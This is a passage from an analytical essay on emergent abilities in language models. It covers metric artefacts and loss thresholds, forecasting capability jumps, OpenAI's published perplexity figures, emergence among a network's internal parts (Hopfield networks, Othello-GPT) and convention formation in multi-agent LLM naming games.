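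On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold of about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school math problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller runs scored clearly above chance on any of them.

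The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement is not learning. If the four answers are equally common, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows any ability, and the models reached that level only after the loss had passed the threshold.

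Du's team applies the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as Du's team suspects, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks they graphed. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. On this reading, the smooth curves show that the smaller models' confidence becomes less misplaced with scale, while they remain no better than chance at identifying the right answers.

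This is a good reply, but it has two limits. First, the team used continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice examinations, so the threshold in the mathematics problems could still come from exact-match scoring. Second, the curve bends at the threshold and scores then climb gradually as the loss falls, which fits "absent, then present" better than it fits a sudden leap. In their formula, too, performance is zero when the loss is above a threshold η and rises as the loss falls below it.

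Du and colleagues also use the formula to explain the older graphs. With the amount of training data fixed, the loss falls toward a floor *L*∞ as the number of parameters *N* grows, following *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)ᵅ, where α is now positive. The ability appears at the size where this expression equals η. A threshold in loss therefore looks like a threshold in size as long as developers hold everything else constant. The value 2.2 is specific to the training text and to how the developers split it into tokens.

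Other evidence for real breaks is more scattered. Berti and colleagues think the metric argument fails on four tasks because discontinuities remain: modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and transcription into the phonetic alphabet. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training, which makes a pure metric artefact unlikely in this case. But these changes occurred during the training of one small model, and they don't imply a sudden change from one finished model to a larger one.

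### Luck in training

Each point on most published curves comes from a single training run, because large models cost too much to train twice. To see how much results vary between runs, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers repeatedly on artificial tasks. They changed only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting values of the parameters. The tasks tested whether a model trained on short sequences could handle longer ones.

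The results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned to do this and runs that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs changed gradually. A researcher with one run per size would have missed this and seen a curve that could look almost straight or have a sudden break, depending on the seeds. Zhao and colleagues found support for the same account in the MMLU scores of a population of language models.

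For example, suppose the chance of a successful training run is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. Someone who trains one of each will see failure, failure and success about a third of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32), and may well conclude that the ability emerges at the largest size. A continuous metric would not correct this mistake, because the models in the failed runs really did not learn the ability. Two particular models can therefore differ sharply even if there is no sharp threshold in scale, a possibility that neither Wei's team nor Schaeffer's had considered in detail.

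### Forecasting a jump before it happens

When Schaeffer and colleagues call improvement "predictable", they mostly mean that the points lie on a smooth curve once all the models exist. A forecast has to be made from the small models alone, before the larger ones exist. This looks feasible for arithmetic. A forecaster could measure the loss on correct sums in several small models, extend the trend, and use *p*ᴸ to estimate accuracy. The forecaster would still have to choose the task in advance and trust that the trend continues.

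Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict. A later study led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The correct option has become ten times as probable, but the grade is still zero. Predicting the grade therefore also requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option will change. Each step from raw probability to final grade weakens the relation with scale.

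Du and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work by Xia and colleagues, who had reported smooth improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Xia's team measured the probability that models assigned to the correct options. The probability of the wrong options was rising too, and the two probabilities diverged only near the end of training.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the scale at which a jump occurs. They took models that did no better than chance when given a few examples in the prompt and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a smaller scale than untuned ones, and more task data lowers that scale further. The team varied the amount of data, measured how the scale changed, and extrapolated to estimate the scale at which models would begin to beat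 chance without fine-tuning.

They tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models had already shown the ability, so they could check the predictions. In some cases the method correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times as much training computation would beat chance. Predicting a jump in advance refutes the idea that emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition, but the method's range is short. GPT-3's largest model took about 13 times as much computation as the next largest, more than three times that range. The method also requires fine-tuning a model on the task, so it can't predict abilities on tasks that nobody has thought of.

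### What the loss did in 2026

Every method described so far assumes that forecasters can at least predict the loss. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a common measure of progress for the industry. The published losses also provided an unplanned test of that assumption.

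The figures are log-perplexities, or average losses per token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the next token.

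Such small differences multiply over long stretches of text, just as *p* does in *p*ᴸ. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a model about ten times as likely to reproduce a typical run of ten tokens exactly, and about ten billion times as likely to reproduce a run of 100. Solving a problem differs from reproducing a given text because a problem usually has many acceptable answers, but the comparison gives some idea of how a modest change in loss could accompany a large change in what models can do.

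Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured the sevenfold acceleration since early 2026 by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which all come from tests on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the older line from February to November would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02, whereas the newer line gives almost 0.12.

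Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In a power law, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor, so the absolute gains shrink. If that loss started at 0.50 and each year's growth in computation removed a tenth of what was left, it would fall by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and about 0.041 in the third.

The graph doesn't show that the scaling laws failed, because it plots loss against the date, while the laws relate loss to parameters, data and computation. OpenAI could have followed a scaling law exactly and still produced this curve by increasing computation faster or by improving its methods. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training FLOPs, which would help separate these possibilities.

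In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an explanation of this kind, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem in early 2026. Two years of ordinary research gains and unused computing power could then take effect within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw admits that this explanation may be wrong. If it is right, the acceleration is partly catching up, and one should not extrapolate the steep trend far into the future.

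Some writers also doubt the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

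### From loss to abilities

Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not show which abilities come with it. Overfeed.news reports that, according to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The first statement resembles Du's thresholds, except that OpenAI chose the number after seeing the results. The second is a forecast, but it is too vague to be proved wrong because it doesn't specify an ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues warned in 2024 that lower losses might bring no new tipping points.

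Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but what happens after pretraining now matters too much for loss alone to be sufficient. Like the three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores (127 and 149), according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz similarly interprets OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

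Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, capability rose over time about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If the figure is roughly right, a forecaster who knew every future pretraining loss would still miss a large part of the improvement.

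Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems in his post. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four that he names: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss has no direct link to evaluations that people could act on, it omits progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. A power law needs a value for this floor, *L*∞, so two forecasters with the same data but different guesses about it will predict different losses, and their predictions will diverge more the further ahead they look.

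### Is the change sharp, was it foreseen, and is the ability new?

Much of the dispute comes from treating whether the jumps are real and whether they are predictable as one question. How sharply a performance curve rises depends on the metric, the spacing of the model sizes and the number of training runs behind each point. GPT-3's performance on addition improves sharply with scale when measured by exact match and gradually when measured by edit distance, and both descriptions are correct.

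A change counts as foreseen if forecasters could describe it before the larger model existed. Snell's team anticipated some steep rises. The loss in 2026 departed far from the earlier trend, even though it involved no all-or-nothing metric. Forecasters can therefore foresee a sharp change and still be surprised by a gradual one. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that many reported changes were sharp, but said much less about how to forecast the next one.

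Novelty is the hardest of the three to judge from scores. When tested on enough questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model got some four-digit sums right. It may have been carrying out a weak version of the procedure that the largest model uses, or it may have guessed each digit from surface patterns and occasionally been right by chance. Either would produce the same low score and could lead to the same smooth curve. Telling them apart requires examining how the network computes the answer.

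## Whether a single large model shows emergence among its own parts

A neural network is itself a large collection of interacting units, which complicates the division between emergence with scale and emergence from interaction. If a model can add because of how those units interact, then emergence with scale might just be emergence from interaction, with artificial neurons in place of agents.

### Hopfield's memory

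In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield asked whether some of the brain's abilities might be a "spontaneous collective consequence" of many simple neurons interacting. According to McKenzie, Hopfield received his half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics largely for this paper.

Each neuron in Hopfield's model is either on or off. At random moments, it adds up the strengths of its connections from neurons that are on, and switches on if the total is above a threshold or off if it is below. A memory is a pattern of on and off across the whole network. To store memories, Hopfield strengthens the connection between two neurons for every memory in which their states match, and weakens it for every memory in which they differ. A network that starts from a damaged memory then usually settles into the complete one, although no single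 neuron contains the memory and nobody programs the repair. If connections are equally strong in both directions, no switch can raise *E* = −½ Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ, where *V*ᵢ is the state of neuron *i* (0 or 1) and *T*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j*. The network therefore moves toward lower *E* until it reaches a stable pattern.

Hopfield found that a network of *N* neurons can hold about 0.15*N* memories before errors become severe. His formula for the noise between memories implies that when 15 memories are stored, each neuron in a 30-neuron network has about a 15% chance of being pushed out of its correct state. The chance falls to 3% with 100 neurons and 0.05% with 300. The smallest network fails, the middle one keeps about half of the memories in good condition, and the largest should keep nearly all of them.

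This example fits both definitions of emergence because the large network has an ability that the small one lacks, and no single neuron has that ability. Scale has its effect here through interaction among neurons, so the objection is right in at least one case.

Hopfield's downhill argument does not apply to transformer language models. He attributes all his interesting results to strong connections that run backwards as well as forwards, so that neurons influence one another in loops. A transformer passes information forward through its layers, and its output returns as input only when it writes the next token. The general point that an ability can be spread over many units still applies.

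### The case for calling single models emergent

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík applies similar reasoning to modern networks. An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. If that function were linear, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, so the network's power depends on how its nonlinear units combine. Havlík thinks that nobody could work out an ability such as recognising cats from the behaviour of each neuron, and that engineers have to train the network to find out what it can do. His argument extends Bedau's weak emergence from properties found by running a system to abilities found by training one.

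Havlík objects that the 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues describes only what appears on a graph. If engineers had only ever built large models, nobody would have seen a small model fail, so nobody could have called any ability emergent, yet the models would work exactly as they do now. This is a good argument that the scale definition does not describe a mechanism.

Havlík's alternative, however, is too broad. The six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 also consists of nonlinear units, and its wrong sums come from all of them together, just as the larger model's correct sums do. If every output of every network is emergent, calling an output emergent doesn't distinguish a model that can add from one that can't.

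Havlík also stresses how sensitive networks are to small changes. In one study he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had the same effect as choosing all of them again at random. That makes the final weights practically impossible to derive. Hopfield, by contrast, looked for properties that persist when the details of the model change. The two views are compatible, because if two training runs end with different weights but the same ability, the ability must depend on something less detailed than the weights.

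### A description that predicts behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to reserve "emergence" for cases where they can identify new coarse-grained variables inside the network that account for its successful performance. These variables must screen off the details, meaning that someone who knows them can predict the behaviour without knowing the individual weights and activations (the values that neurons take for a given input).

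A sharp or surprising score is not enough to show emergence among a model's own parts. A model could correctly add 80% of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers by memorising most of the answers. Another model could get the same score by learning the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Only the second has a short internal description, in terms of columns and carries, that predicts its answers to new sums.

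Krakauer and colleagues write that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation allows a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system uses a compressed internal representation to work more accurately or efficiently.
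4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small internal "alphabet" whose elements it can combine to represent many different things.
5. **Generalisation:** abilities that the system acquired on one task help it with others.

Even the first two conditions require evidence from inside the system. As a network grows, for example, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues reject other researchers' proposal that this is a case of emergence, because ordinary regression can produce the same curve. They are more persuaded by unpublished work in which Guth and Ménard found that the peak in the error coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of an image network's weights.

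Krakauer and colleagues do not say which of their conditions are enough to show emergence. Generalisation alone would be a weak test, since a model can transfer a skill without anyone having found a variable that explains it. The conditions work better as kinds of evidence that a system meets the minimum requirement of having a coarse-grained description that predicts its behaviour.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using such descriptions internally to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. Physicists, for instance, apply the inverse square law to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models showed emergent capability at best. Higher scores alone could not establish emergent intelligence, because their definition depends on how little effort a model needs as well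 as whether it succeeds.

### Order from simple parts and order from data

Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-out" emergence for cases where complex behaviour comes out of simple parts with simple interactions. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, and nobody designed or trained them to do this. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from the surroundings. Training also adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, whereas the silicon atoms in quartz are all alike.

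A language model's complex output is therefore weaker evidence of emergence, since the complexity may already have been in its training data. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal detail for every detail of that data and no coarse-grained description.

Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues include flocking birds, whose rules evolved, and Hopfield's memory network among their examples because scientists have identified both the local mechanism and the large-scale result in each. Hopfield's network stores patterns supplied from outside, but interactions among its neurons repair damaged ones.

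The distinction is harder to apply to training. Krakauer and colleagues say they would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. But training a language model rewards good predictions without specifying the internal variables that produce them. A network can therefore form variables that its developers didn't design, even if they wanted the resulting behaviour.

### A program that is almost finished

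Krakauer and colleagues imagine a program inside a network that works only once its last part, such as a control loop, is in place. Suppose the program can add two digits and carry, but has no loop to move it from one column to the next. It gets every multi-digit sum wrong. Once training adds the loop, its score jumps from 0 to 100%.

If a smaller model contains the incomplete program and a larger model contains the complete one, the ability is emergent under the 2022 definition. Krakauer and colleagues say that the jump in score does not make the ability emergent. Their reasoning holds up, because the variables that matter, the columns and carries, were mostly present before the jump. The complete program may still have a coarse-grained description, but the jump is not evidence of one. Unlike the objection about metrics, this argument applies even when the jump appears under every metric.

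### The Othello model's internal board

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. This model, Othello-GPT, has 25 million parameters, and more than 99% of its moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

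A model that predicts legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves might have learned superficial patterns in the lists, or it might be keeping track of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second possibility with a story. You are playing Othello when an unseen listener starts calling out next moves, nearly all of them legal. You then find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact position of your game, and conclude that the listener is using the grid.

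Researchers look for such a grid with a probe, a small program trained to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features of it. This suggests that the representation of the board doesn't depend on the details of one network. But a probe can find information that the network never uses.

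The model represents the board linearly, so a probe can read each square from weighted sums of the activations. It represents the discs that each move flips in the same way. To test whether the model uses this representation of the board, researchers edited the activations along the directions the probes had found. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that these edits changed the model's behaviour.

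Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT a possible case of emergence through compression, but say there is only weak evidence that the network's internal board causes its legal moves. This seems too harsh, because the editing experiments test exactly that. Their more serious doubt rests on a 2024 post by Lin and colleagues, which describes the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules instead of one compact procedure. If this is right, the 64 squares are still a short description of what the network represents about the position, but the process that updates them may not have one.

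A further test would give the model two different orders of moves that lead to the same position. If the board screens off the history of the game, the model should predict the same next moves in both cases. Producing legal moves is not enough to show that it does. Krakauer and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that success at next-token prediction is an unreliable guide to whether a model has an accurate picture of its world.

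Othello-GPT also illustrates how this kind of emergence differs from emergence with scale. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that even transformers with one layer and one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) form a linear representation of the board, which becomes stronger in deeper models. If the smallest models also have this representation, it does not appear only at large scale, but it could still meet the criterion of Krakauer and colleagues.

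### Syntax and a drop in loss

A study of syntax by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes closer to combining the two. As Krakauer and colleagues describe it, the loss on test data fell nonlinearly as the network acquired a new internal structure for syntax, and this structure seemed to allow a simpler description. They compare this to flocking and call it a candidate for emergence through scaling.

This is better evidence than a jump in benchmark scores because it connects a change in performance to a specific change inside the network. The loss is also a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the drop. However, Chen's team observed the change during training, not between finished models of different sizes.

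### Measuring interaction inside a model

Some researchers try to measure how much a network's parts depend on one another without first working out what each part represents. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome, meaning information that the parts provide together but none provides alone. For example, if a stairwell light has a switch at each end, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. Information is redundant if several parts each provide it, so that losing one part does little harm.

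Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy inside language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded how strongly each attention head responded while a model wrote 100 tokens, and estimated the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern among its experts, which are sub-networks that the model switches between. In Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at first and formed gradually.

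The team then added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads or the most redundant ones. The result is good evidence that the middle layers matter for mathematics and that training organises them. It doesn't identify variables that predict the model's answers, in the way that the board predicts Othello-GPT's output. The team also didn't compare small and large models to see whether new abilities come with more synergy. The measurements are coarse, since they reduce each head's output to one number and leave out the other main component of each layer, which contains a significant share of the parameters.

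Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not specify what counts as a part. In a language model it could be a neuron, a head or a whole layer, and the choice limits what a result can show. Their standard is also low, because when they apply the theory to people working with AI, they treat any synergy above zero as enough, which even the stairwell light would have.

In *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024) propose a "degree of emergence" based on the network's connections. They treat strongly connected neurons as close together, count how many neurons lie within various distances of each one, and track how the pattern of counts changes during training. They offer the result as a proxy for abilities, but it describes the network as a whole, so it could not show whether a model had learned to add or to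 translate.

### Lone models and populations

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, appear to take the opposite view from Havlík. They describe a single language model as a static artefact that shows hardly any of the emergent properties "we associate with life", and say that populations of models have dynamics that isolated models lack. They compare agents to the cells of an organism, which biologists can treat as units when studying the whole body, even though each cell is enormously complex inside.

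Najarro and colleagues disagree with Havlík less than it seems. They work in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems, and are interested in how populations adapt, form shared norms and pass on culture over time. A finished model whose parameters no longer change does little of this alone, but its abilities could still arise from its neurons, as Havlík claims.

Part of the contrast between lone models and populations is also true by definition, since a norm needs more than one party. The populations that most interest Najarro and colleagues consist of agents with lasting memory, tools and the freedom to act without a prompt. Comparing such a population with a bare model changes both the number of agents and what each agent can do. A single agent with the same memory and tools might adapt as well, so it is the fairer comparison for testing whether interaction makes the difference.

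### Comparing two systems, or a whole with its parts

The scale definition compares separately trained systems, while the part-whole definition compares a system with its own parts. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 separately, and they share no parameters, so the smaller model is not a part of the larger one. Its failure at addition is therefore no evidence of what any part of the larger model can do.

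Neither kind of emergence implies the other. A longer phone book can answer questions that a shorter one can't, but each answer is in a single entry, so the entries don't need to interact. The representation of the Othello board is spread over many units but appears even in tiny models. Hopfield's 15 memories meet both definitions, and showing this takes two comparisons, one with a smaller network and one with a single neuron.

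McKenzie suggests another option, which is to compare a system with a random arrangement of its parts. An untrained network has the same number of neurons and connections as the trained one, but random weights. If only the trained version can do the task, the ability depends on the arrangement and not just on the number of parts. The snapshots of Pythia-1B allow this kind of comparison, but the curves in the 2022 paper do not.

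The objection is therefore partly right. A model's abilities do depend on interactions among its units, and in some cases adding units may be what makes those interactions work. But a graph of scores against model size is not evidence about those interactions. Neurons are also not equivalent to agents. A single neuron's failure to answer a question is trivial because it cannot read one, whereas researchers can test an agent on the same task alone and then in a group to measure what the interaction adds.

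## Behaviour that arises only when agents interact

A test for emergence from interaction keeps the model and its instructions fixed and changes only whether the agents can influence one another. A pattern counts as emergent only if the interacting group shows it and no agent shows it alone.

The model's parameters don't change during such an experiment, so each agent is a fixed rule that turns a memory into probabilities for the next choice. Interaction changes only the memories, so a group can do something new only because its members have memories that a lone agent would not have.

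Agreement alone does not meet the definition. When Ashery and colleagues let groups of Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups consistently settled on "A". But an agent with no memory also chose "A" far more often than any other letter, so the groups' agreement reflected a preference their members already had. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives an example from animal research. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the pattern, and the animals need not affect each other.

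An experimenter can vary the number of agents (the population size, *N*), who meets whom, how much each agent remembers, and the rules of exchange, such as what the agents see and what earns a reward. These choices can determine the result. In the naming experiment, each agent saw only its own partners' choices, and groups of up to 200 reached agreement. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers let each agent see the state of the whole population, groups above a certain size failed to reach an ordered state.

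Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) set a stricter standard in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They prefer to speak of emergence only when local interactions produce coordination across a whole population without any central institution. This excludes experiments that reward agents for group-wide agreement or tell them what the group is doing. Behaviour can emerge from interaction without meeting this standard, but the stricter design rules out the simple explanation that the agents agree because someone asked them to.

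### The naming game

The naming game, which the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced in 1995, is a model of how a population could come to share a word without anyone choosing it. In the standard version, each agent keeps a list of words for one object, and the list starts out empty. Each step of the game goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
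3. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word. If not, the hearer adds it.

A small example shows how a chance lead spreads. Suppose four agents know only the word M and two know only Q. An M agent speaks to a Q agent, and the other Q agent speaks to an M agent. Each hearer learns the other word, so three agents now know only M, one knows only Q and two know both.

One of the undecided agents now listens to another agent at random. Of the five it might hear, three will say M, one will say Q and one is equally likely to say either, so it has a 70% chance of hearing M. If an M agent speaks to it, it deletes Q, and the remaining undecided agent then has an 80% chance of hearing M. No agent prefers M to Q, but each one that settles on M makes the next more likely to do so too.

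Researchers have also run the game with people. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), by Centola and Baronchelli, describes three phases in the model: agents invent words, the words spread and compete, and the population converges on one. How long this takes depends heavily on the network of who can meet whom.

In the version Ashery and colleagues ran with language models, both agents in a pair choose at the same time, and the list of names appears in random order. Each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. The prompt gives the agent its last five encounters and the objective of collecting as many points as possible. It describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", although the agent's partner keeps changing. The model must state its choice before its reasons, so that the wording of the reasons can't influence the choice.

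### A few rounds with a real model

The team measured how Llama 3.1 70B responds to each possible memory early in a game with two words, M and Q. With an empty memory, it chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, a difference from half that chance could explain. After one match, it repeated the word at least 99% of the time. After one mismatch, it switched to its partner's word at least 95% of the time.

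A divided group can move closer to agreement because agents respond to older encounters as well as their latest one. If they always followed only the latest, two agents that mismatched would swap words, and the number of agents using each word would stay the same.

Suppose six agents play two rounds. In round one, agent 1 meets agent 2, 3 meets 4, and 5 meets 6. In round two, 1 meets 4, 2 meets 5, and 3 meets 6. By chance, four of the six agents choose M in each round, so M leads. The table shows what each agent chose and saw, followed by the measured probability that an agent with this memory chooses M next. The last column covers a second game in which M and Q are swapped throughout, so Q leads.

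| Agent | Round 1 (own choice, partner's) | Round 2 (own choice, partner's) | Chance of M next | Chance of Q next, if M and Q trade places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, Q | Q, M | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Q, M | M, M | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | M, Q | Q, M | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Q, M | M, Q | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | M, M | M, M | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | M, M | M, Q | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Expected number of agents | | | 4.4 | 3.1 |

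An initial lead of 4 agents grows to an average of 4.4 when M is ahead, but shrinks to 3.1 when Q is ahead. The difference comes mostly from agents that have just had a mismatch. After two mismatches, an agent favours M whichever word it played first. An agent with no memory doesn't show this preference, but it matters in a group, where mixed records are common at the start.

### A preference that no agent starts with

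Ashery and colleagues define collective bias as a group's tendency to settle on one of two equally good options more often than its members' starting preferences explain. They ran the two-word game 40 times for each of four models, with 24 agents in each group. In separate tests of agents with empty memories, none of the models significantly preferred either word.

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. These results are far too lopsided to be explained by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which is much weaker evidence of a preference, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

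The effect also depends on which words the agents choose between. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob", but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily happen by chance. The experiment therefore shows that unbiased agents can form a strongly biased group, but not that they always do.

One possible cause of the bias is the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The team tested this by repeating the early-memory measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training. They used two random character strings as the words, chosen so that the model initially had almost no preference between them. By the second encounter it chose one of them 63% of the time, so the bias can arise without the extra training.

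### How a few agents overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed on a word, its members' memories contain only matches on that word, and in most cases the group keeps using it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly such conventions hold by adding "committed" agents, which always use the other word, and looking for the smallest number that could convert the whole group.

| Model | Runs that settled on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
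|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. The models' tipping points range from 0 to 67%, and at 67% the committed agents are a majority. In three of the four models, the word that groups tend to choose is harder to overturn. With Claude, whose preference for M was doubtful, overturning either word took the same number of committed agents.

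A group of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. A few agents occasionally chose M, and the resulting mismatches led to memories that favoured M further.

The exact numbers depend on the test. For most of the models, the group had to convert within 30 population rounds (one population round is *N* encounters), so a smaller minority that needed longer would not count. The Llama 3 groups were also twice as large, and their agents had a memory of only three encounters, so their figures are hard to compare with the others.

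### Whether the agents already know the game

Language models' training data includes text about coordination games, and perhaps about the naming game itself. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this could explain the results without any spontaneous group behaviour. When they showed a model the prompt and asked whether it resembled a known theory, its output identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. They also object that the rules mechanically bias agents towards the last word they matched on, which would make later agreement trivial.

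Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that repeating a successful word would not by itself lead a population to agree on one word. Different pairs match on different words, so if every agent stuck to its first success, the group would stay divided. They also asked several models, five times each, whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that interprets the prompt as a two-player game has no reason to aim for agreement among all 24 agents.

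The reply is most convincing about which word wins. Knowing the theory of coordination games gives an agent no reason to choose M over Q, and if the models were merely reproducing the expected outcome, a few committed agents would not be able to reverse it. Training data may well explain why each agent repeats a successful word. That is compatible with emergence from interaction, which concerns the group's behaviour rather than the origin of each agent's habits.

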